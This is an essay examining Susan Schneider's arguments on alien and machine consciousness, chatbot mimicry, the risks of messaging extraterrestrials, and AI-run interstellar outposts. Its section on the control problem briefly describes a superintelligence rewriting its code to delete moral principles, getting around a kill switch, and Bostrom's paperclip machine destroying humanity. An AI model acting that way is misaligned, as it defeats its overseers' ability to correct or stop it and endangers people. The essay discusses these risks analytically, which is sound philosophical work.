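The best argument for expecting conscious aliens doesn't require testing them. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, call a being "behaviorally sophisticated" if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whatever goes on inside it. They assume such beings arise independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. Many astrobiologists would put the figure far higher. If humans were the only conscious ones among them, we would be inexplicably lucky, as if Earth happened to be at the exact centre of the universe. Without evidence to the contrary, we should assume we aren't special in this way.

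This doesn't show that most sophisticated aliens are conscious. If only one in ten were, we wouldn't have needed much luck to be among them. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore add a principle of symmetry: if some sophisticated beings are conscious and others aren't, we should expect an important difference between the two groups. We should presume that a sophisticated alien is conscious unless we have a specific reason for doubt, such as finding that it can't learn flexibly or that its interior is solid wood.

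A critic could reply that our being conscious isn't a matter of luck. Only conscious beings can notice that they are conscious, so they will always find themselves among the conscious ones, however few there are. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that if we define observers by their behaviour, a nonconscious alien astronomer would also count as one. That won't satisfy anyone who thinks we could never have turned out to be such an astronomer. But the symmetry principle doesn't depend on luck, and it would still be odd for two species to behave alike and differ only in consciousness for no reason.

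The argument also counts against tying consciousness to our own chemistry. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, but Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a search that found thousands of other sets that do as well on certain important properties. Silicon could play a part in carbon-based life that used sulfuric acid instead of water. It would be strange if, of all these chemistries, only ours could support feeling. But Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about computer chips. Pober assumes that today's chips can't support consciousness until someone shows otherwise, while Schwitzgebel thinks that anyone who rules them out must give an argument.

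### Is a postbiological alien a mimic?

Schwitzgebel and Pober withdraw the presumption of consciousness for machines built to imitate conscious beings. They compare such machines to viceroy butterflies, a textbook case of mimicry. Viceroys evolved to look like monarchs because predators avoid monarchs, which are toxic. A predator therefore can't reliably judge from a viceroy's colours whether it is toxic. Similarly, a toy says "hello" because children recognise the sound as a human greeting, not because the toy intends to greet anyone.

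Language models are a more complicated case. In the first stage of training, developers reward a model only for matching human text. If people had written different things, the model's output would differ too, even if the rest of the world were the same. This training is enough to explain why a model talks about its feelings, so we can't infer from the talk that the feelings exist. They might exist anyway, just as a viceroy butterfly might happen to be toxic to some predator. Training that rewards correct answers or successful actions also makes a model less of a pure mimic.

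On Schwitzgebel and Pober's view, a postbiological alien counts as conscious by default. They say we should tentatively assume that newly encountered aliens aren't mimics, "even if they have a technological origin". They reason that a civilisation would design its probes to explore, experiment and repair themselves, and would have little reason to make them imitate anyone.

An alien's history could overturn that assumption. A species that moved gradually from neurons to chips would still be acting on its own goals, so it wouldn't be a mimic. A machine that learned to talk from its makers' writings would be a mimic, even if its makers died out long before we met it. A probe that studied our broadcasts and greeted us in friendly English would be mimicking us in that greeting, but its other behaviour could still be evidence of consciousness. A machine that began as a mimic might do little mimicking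 after a million years of acting in the world.

Schneider could accept the Copernican argument for species at our own stage and still say that experience fades once they become superintelligent. We would then be conscious because our species is young, which requires no special luck. But she would need a specific reason to think experience does fade, and the arguments from silicon and efficiency show only that it might. So an alien superintelligence with no history of mimicry is probably conscious, but the case for this is weak.

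### Chatbots, brain tissue and physics

Early in 2025, dozens of ChatGPT users wrote to Schneider because the chatbot had told them it was "waking up". She replied in Scientific American that such claims are not evidence for or against a chatbot being conscious. A chatbot's training data are full of people's beliefs about minds and feelings, so it builds a map of concepts that resembles ours, which she calls a "crowdsourced neocortex". In her error theory, she uses this resemblance to explain why people wrongly conclude that chatbots have inner lives.

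The error theory is close to the mimicry argument. Both remove a reason to believe that chatbots are conscious, without showing that they aren't. Schneider and Schwitzgebel wrote a white paper on the subject, "Is AI Conscious?", with David Sahner and Mark Bailey, according to Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025).

It also follows that the ACT doesn't suit today's chatbots. Older symbolic systems kept the program separate from the stored information, so researchers could leave out anything about consciousness. In deep learning, the data shape the program. Schneider told the John Templeton Foundation that systems trained on our data will inevitably claim to be conscious as they grow, and that nobody can run the ACT on them. She would use it before a system has learned about consciousness, which would be difficult with a language model because so much human writing is about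 how people feel. The philosopher Barbara Montero has suggested that the ACT is too demanding. Schneider answers in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* that she never meant it as a requirement and wants a range of tests, including Spectral Phi, a new measure she developed with Bailey.

Schneider now gives biology more weight than she did in 2015. She told the Templeton Foundation that our best current evidence is that biological systems are conscious. She therefore considers AI built from living neurons, including systems that use organoids (small pieces of lab-grown, brain-like tissue), a more serious candidate for consciousness than chatbots. In the November 2025 article she writes that biological AI systems "do exhibit at least a basic level of consciousness", but later puts them in a "Grey Zone" of uncertain cases. That zone also includes neuromorphic systems, which are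 nonbiological but copy brain processes more closely than ordinary computers do.

Schneider's view is close to the biological naturalism she once opposed, but she still thinks that a nonbiological machine could be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a form of biological naturalism in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, where he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Schneider and Seth both think brain-like or lifelike machines are more likely to be conscious than today's chatbots.

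Schneider's own theory of consciousness, Superpsychism, which she developed with Bailey, holds that consciousness arises from quantum coherence and entanglement at a level beneath spacetime, according to PRISM. Coherence lets the parts of a system act together as one quantum state, and entanglement links particles so that nobody can fully describe one without the others. Schneider regards the theory as a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of the physical world, and she uses resonance to connect the quantum level to brain activity. The theory is speculative, and scientists in the field disagree sharply. She says her case about chatbots doesn't depend on it.

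If the theory is right, an alien's consciousness would depend on whether its hardware maintained the right patterns of quantum coherence, not on how intelligent it was or whether it ran on silicon. We couldn't learn from a radio message whether it had those patterns.

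## What follows for contacting aliens and sending AI into space?

Schneider thinks that not knowing what kind of mind will receive a message sent into space is a good reason not to send one. Her argument starts from a worry about AI on Earth.

### The control problem on Earth and elsewhere

The control problem is how to control an AI that is far more intelligent than the people who built it. Schneider takes the problem from Bostrom, and in UConn Today she retells his example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine destroys humanity without malice, because human cells are usable material and its goal doesn't take people into account.

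In her Nautilus essay, Schneider gives several reasons why a superintelligence would be hard to control. We may be unable to predict its goals. Moral principles are difficult to program without loopholes, and a machine that can rewrite its own code could delete those principles. It could also get around a kill switch. If other civilisations have built superintelligences, some may have failed to control them. Such a machine's goals could conflict with those of biological life, and it would be cleverer and more durable than any hostile biological alien.

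The analogy with Earth isn't exact. A species that upgrades itself, as Schneider expects many to do, has no separate machine to lose control of, though its goals could still change greatly over a million years. The paperclip machine also threatens people because it shares a planet with them, whereas an alien machine would be far away. One that was crossing the galaxy in search of raw materials would reach Earth whether or not we had sent a message. A message increases the danger only if some machine would harm us after learning about us but would otherwise have left us alone, perhaps because it would treat us as rivals. The control problem is a reason to expect some hostile machines, but we can infer little from it about how many would harm us only after learning that we exist.

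### Would a machine that feels nothing care about us?

Schneider also links the danger to whether the AI is conscious. Most of us recoil from killing a chimp but not from eating an apple, because we think the chimp has experiences like ours. A conscious AI might recognise from its own experience that we can have experiences too. An AI that feels nothing would have no experience of its own to draw on, so Schneider asks why it would value biological minds as we do.

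She has since qualified this. In a 2026 podcast for the John Templeton Foundation, she said that conscious systems might turn out to be safer, but that we would have to test this case by case. She pointed out that the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer was conscious and enjoyed dismembering people. As a less extreme example, most people believe that pigs can suffer, and many eat them. A conscious, silicon-based alien might also doubt that biological brains like ours can feel anything.

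A machine without feelings would still protect us if its makers gave it the goal of preserving living things and that goal lasted. Schneider could reply that the goal may not last in a machine that rewrites itself, but a conscious machine's goals may not last either. So consciousness may improve our chances a little, but we couldn't rely on it to protect us.

### The case against sending messages

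In 2015 Schneider didn't expect aliens to invade. "Would you really cross the universe to interact with an ant?" she asked UConn Today, adding that Shostak also suspected superintelligent aliens would have little interest in us. Shostak still favoured Active SETI and wanted to beam the entire Internet into space. Schneider objected that even a 1 percent chance of a harmful superintelligence was too high. In 2016 she called Active SETI "reckless" and argued that one hostile civilisation among millions could be catastrophic.

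These two figures measure different things. The 1 percent is the chance that a superintelligence could be harmful. The chance that a message causes a disaster is lower, because someone would also have to receive the message, be able and willing to act on it across interstellar distances, and not have found us without it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three conditions has a 10 percent chance. The risk from sending is then one in 100,000. With about eight billion people at stake, that is equivalent to 80,000 expected deaths, which is still a large risk to take to send a greeting.

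How much "one among millions" matters depends on how many civilisations hear us. If one in a million is hostile, a message that reaches a thousand has about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching a hostile one, and a message that reaches a million has a 63 percent chance. A message aimed at a few nearby stars is therefore much safer than one that half the galaxy can hear, although any signal continues past its target.

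Nobody knows what share of civilisations is hostile. Caballero estimated it from humanity's history of warfare, and Taylor published a rebuttal criticising the method, according to *SETI in 2022* (2024). Game theory doesn't settle the matter either. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes a model in which every civilisation does best to stay silent and immediately attack the source of any signal it detects, an idea known as the "Dark Forest" after Liu Cixin's novel. But the model assumes that the danger of annihilation outweighs anything contact could offer.

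Schneider makes a similar assumption. She considers the chance of disaster but never estimates the benefits, and a very small risk can be worth taking if the benefits are large enough. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that contact could help protect humanity, at little expense, from the dangers it creates for itself. Older civilisations might tell us, for example, how young ones usually fail. Borisenko expects most of them to be friendly, because cooperating planets could defend one another against an aggressor and because nothing on Earth would be worth the cost of transporting it between stars.

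This argument is at least as speculative as Schneider's, and Borisenko is far too confident in putting the probability of a friendly civilisation within 100 light years close to one. But it shows the problem with letting a small chance of catastrophe decide the question. There may also be a small chance that by staying silent we miss advice that would have saved us, and the same reasoning would then require us to transmit. Schneider could still accept the first step of Borisenko's plan, a search for the aliens' own beacon, because it would let us listen for advice without first announcing ourselves to everyone.

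### Do they already know we are here?

Shostak's main argument is that silence wouldn't hide us. Shostak writes in *Earth Calling the Cosmos* that any aliens able to threaten Earth must be far more advanced than we are, so they presumably have large antennas and can pick up the television, radio and radar signals we have sent out since the Second World War. Douglas Vakoch, who also advocates transmitting, makes the same case in *The Importance of Active SETI* (Cato Unbound, 2014). He writes that if radio telescopes keep improving as they have since the 1930s, within three centuries ours could detect Earth's television leakage from 500 light years away.

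Schneider replies that these signals are fairly weak and soon blend into the galaxy's natural noise. For ordinary leakage she has support from *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), which gives a range of a few light years at best. Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away our own best equipment, including the planned Square Kilometre Array, could detect various human transmissions in an hour of observing:

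| Transmission | Maximum distance |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, or a message like Arecibo's | 12,000 light years |
| NASA's Deep Space Network, which communicates with spacecraft | 65 light years |
| 4G mobile networks | 4 light years |
| A transmitter like the one on Voyager | 1 light year |

The detection range for Deep Space Network transmissions depends on the assumptions. *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network* (2025) gives about 7 parsecs, or 23 light years, for a half-hour observation.

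Schneider is right about mobile phones but wrong about radar. Sheikh and colleagues put planetary radar in the same class as the 1974 Arecibo message because both are powerful, intermittent beams. Astronomers use this radar to study asteroids and planets, and they don't aim it at stars or repeat it for possible listeners. A deliberate message differs mainly in where it is aimed and how easy it is to recognise.

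Schneider's reply is also hard to reconcile with her own description of the aliens. The table is based on a receiver no better than ours. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a receiver 10,000 times as sensitive would work 100 times as far away and could pick up our mobile networks from 400 light years. A civilisation a billion years older than ours should easily be able to build one.

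Shostak's argument also has limits, because our first strong signals left in about the 1940s and have travelled less than 90 light years. Aliens farther away can't have detected them, however good their antennas are. They might still know that Earth has life. *The Search for Technosignatures* notes that observers around certain stars can see Earth pass in front of the Sun, and could have detected our biosphere billions of years ago. But a planet with life alone is less of a threat, or an attraction, than one that also has radio.

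Vakoch has suggested that aliens who already know about us may be waiting for us to make contact first, in which case a greeting could prompt a reply we wouldn't otherwise get. But a greeting might make as much difference to a hostile civilisation as to a friendly one, so advocates can't easily claim that transmitting is both harmless and useful.

### How long should we wait?

Shostak argued in *Are transmissions to space dangerous?* (2012) that a permanent ban on transmissions would cripple our descendants' activities. It would affect radio links to colonies elsewhere in the solar system, which would spill into deep space, and the radar that helps us work out whether a comet will hit Earth. Schneider asks us only to hold off on deliberate messages until we can be confident that superintelligent AI poses no threat.

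Holding off on transmitting until we solve the AI control problem could mean waiting a very long time, since Schneider reports that many people think it has no solution. It's also unclear why solving it here would make transmitting safe, because we would learn that control is possible, but not that every other civilisation had managed it. One failure among millions would still be just as catastrophic. Schneider hopes that our superintelligent AIs could tell us how safe the galaxy is, but however intelligent they were, they would need evidence about other civilisations.

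Others propose waiting for agreement before sending messages. In February 2015, signatories including Elon Musk and the novelist David Brin called for a worldwide discussion "before any message is sent", The Space Review reported. The philosopher Chelsea Haramia argues in AIA NRW's *Interview Chelsea Haramia* (2025) that such messages need a consensus because they speak for all of humanity and affect everyone. Vakoch said in Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* that this is nice in principle but almost impossible to enforce. As of 2026, no policy limits transmissions. Consent would answer Haramia's objection but not Schneider's, because a hostile machine would be just as dangerous if everyone had agreed to the message.

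### Would we recognise a superintelligence?

In 2015 Schneider tried to identify some goals and abilities that superintelligent aliens would probably have. By the end of 2016 she doubted that we could even recognise their technology. Some scientists look for Dyson spheres, huge structures that capture a star's energy, or for machines that draw energy from black holes. Schneider regards these ideas as guesses based on current technology. She calls it "the height of hubris" to claim that we can foresee the energy needs of a civilisation millions of years ahead of us. An advanced mind might blend in with natural features of the universe, or even, as Scharf has speculated, be in dark matter.

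Advocates of Active SETI can argue that if we don't know how to find aliens, we should let them find us and design a form of contact that our inferior minds can understand. Schneider agrees that this is a reason to transmit, but thinks the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence outweighs it. One danger she has in mind, an alien virus in our AI systems, could reach us even if we sent nothing. *The Search for Technosignatures* mentions a proposal to transmit a language model instead of a short greeting, so that recipients could question it for years while waiting for the next message. If aliens broadcast something like that to everyone, we could catch a virus just by running what we received.

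Schneider proposes building a superintelligence to search for alien intelligence, because "it takes one to know one." In the Templeton podcast she predicts that such an AI could sift through the data SETI has already collected and perhaps find that a signal "was there all along". But on her own account, a new superintelligence on Earth might be as far behind a billion-year-old one as we are. A more modest version of the idea, using AI that falls short of superintelligence, is better. Researchers already use machine learning to filter out human interference, and Zenil and colleagues worked out the two-dimensional layout of the Arecibo message from the signal alone.

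AI can't find a signal that nobody recorded. Borisenko expects a laser beacon that switches on for about a day every ten years. A telescope pointed at the right star for one random hour would have about a 1 in 3,500 chance of seeing it.

On the podcast, Schneider also discussed the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we haven't detected anyone if intelligent life is common. "Maybe we have. Who knows?" she said. She said that most astrobiologists she had worked with point to the size of the universe, which makes visits difficult. Distance explains an absence of biological visitors better than an absence of the durable machines she believes in. She also suggested that advanced civilisations might use quantum entanglement, or whatever spacetime emerges from, to learn about distant places in ways we don't understand. This would require new physics, since in standard quantum theory entanglement alone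 can't carry a message. If aliens had such methods, they might already know about us, which would weaken her case for silence.

Martin Rees is more cautious. According to Centauri Dreams, he says we can't tell whether the silence means advanced aliens are absent or prefer to be quiet.

### AI outposts and conscious probes

In 2016 Schneider called a ban on sending AI into space premature. She argued that by the time we can explore the universe with our own AIs, we will either have lost control of AI, in which case humans won't be launching anything, or have a better grasp of AI safety. But we might control AI well enough to launch it and still not well enough to trust it on its own. And if we had lost control, the machines might launch their own missions, which would make Earth the source of the hostile AI that other civilisations fear.

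In the Templeton podcast, Schneider proposes that once we are more confident about safety, we could set up outposts run by artificial general intelligence, which can reason flexibly across many subjects. One might go near Alpha Centauri. A signal takes about eight years to get there and back, so the outpost would have to process information and make decisions for itself.

The same delay makes the AI very hard to supervise. If it began to misbehave, we would find out more than four years later, and our correction would take another four years to arrive. An AI that is safe enough for a laboratory on Earth, where someone can switch it off, may not be safe enough to send. We would at least have plenty of time to prepare, since the journey would take more than 70,000 years at Voyager 1's speed of about 17 kilometres a second.

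An outpost would also require something very like Active SETI, because to send it instructions we would have to aim a powerful beam at another star system, and the beam would continue beyond that system. Schneider can avoid contradicting herself because she wants both projects to wait for AI safety, but a civilisation that builds outposts can't avoid sending signals that others might detect.

Schneider has considered making the AI in such a mission conscious. She worked on "sentient interstellar probes" at the Institute for Advanced Study and YHouse, a New York think tank, according to her website, and she sketches the idea near the end of *Artificial You*. Humanity may destroy itself, and the Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, but a conscious probe could outlast us and continue to have experiences. She would send one only when we understand both machine consciousness and AI safety,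 because nobody wants "a conscious sociopath in space".

In the podcast Schneider says that such innovations could extend human life as well as conscious life. Her own scepticism that people could survive by uploading their minds makes the claim about human life doubtful. A probe might carry on our interests and memories without being any of us. The claim about conscious life is more plausible, but it matters less if the galaxy is full of conscious aliens, because experience will then continue without our help. The case for the probes is strongest if we are alone or if, as Schneider fears, the other great minds are not conscious.

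Schneider warns against creating machines that suffer, and a conscious probe could spend tens of thousands of years alone, too far away for anyone to help it. If we sent a probe as our legacy because we wrongly believed it was conscious, it would experience nothing, and we might never discover the mistake.
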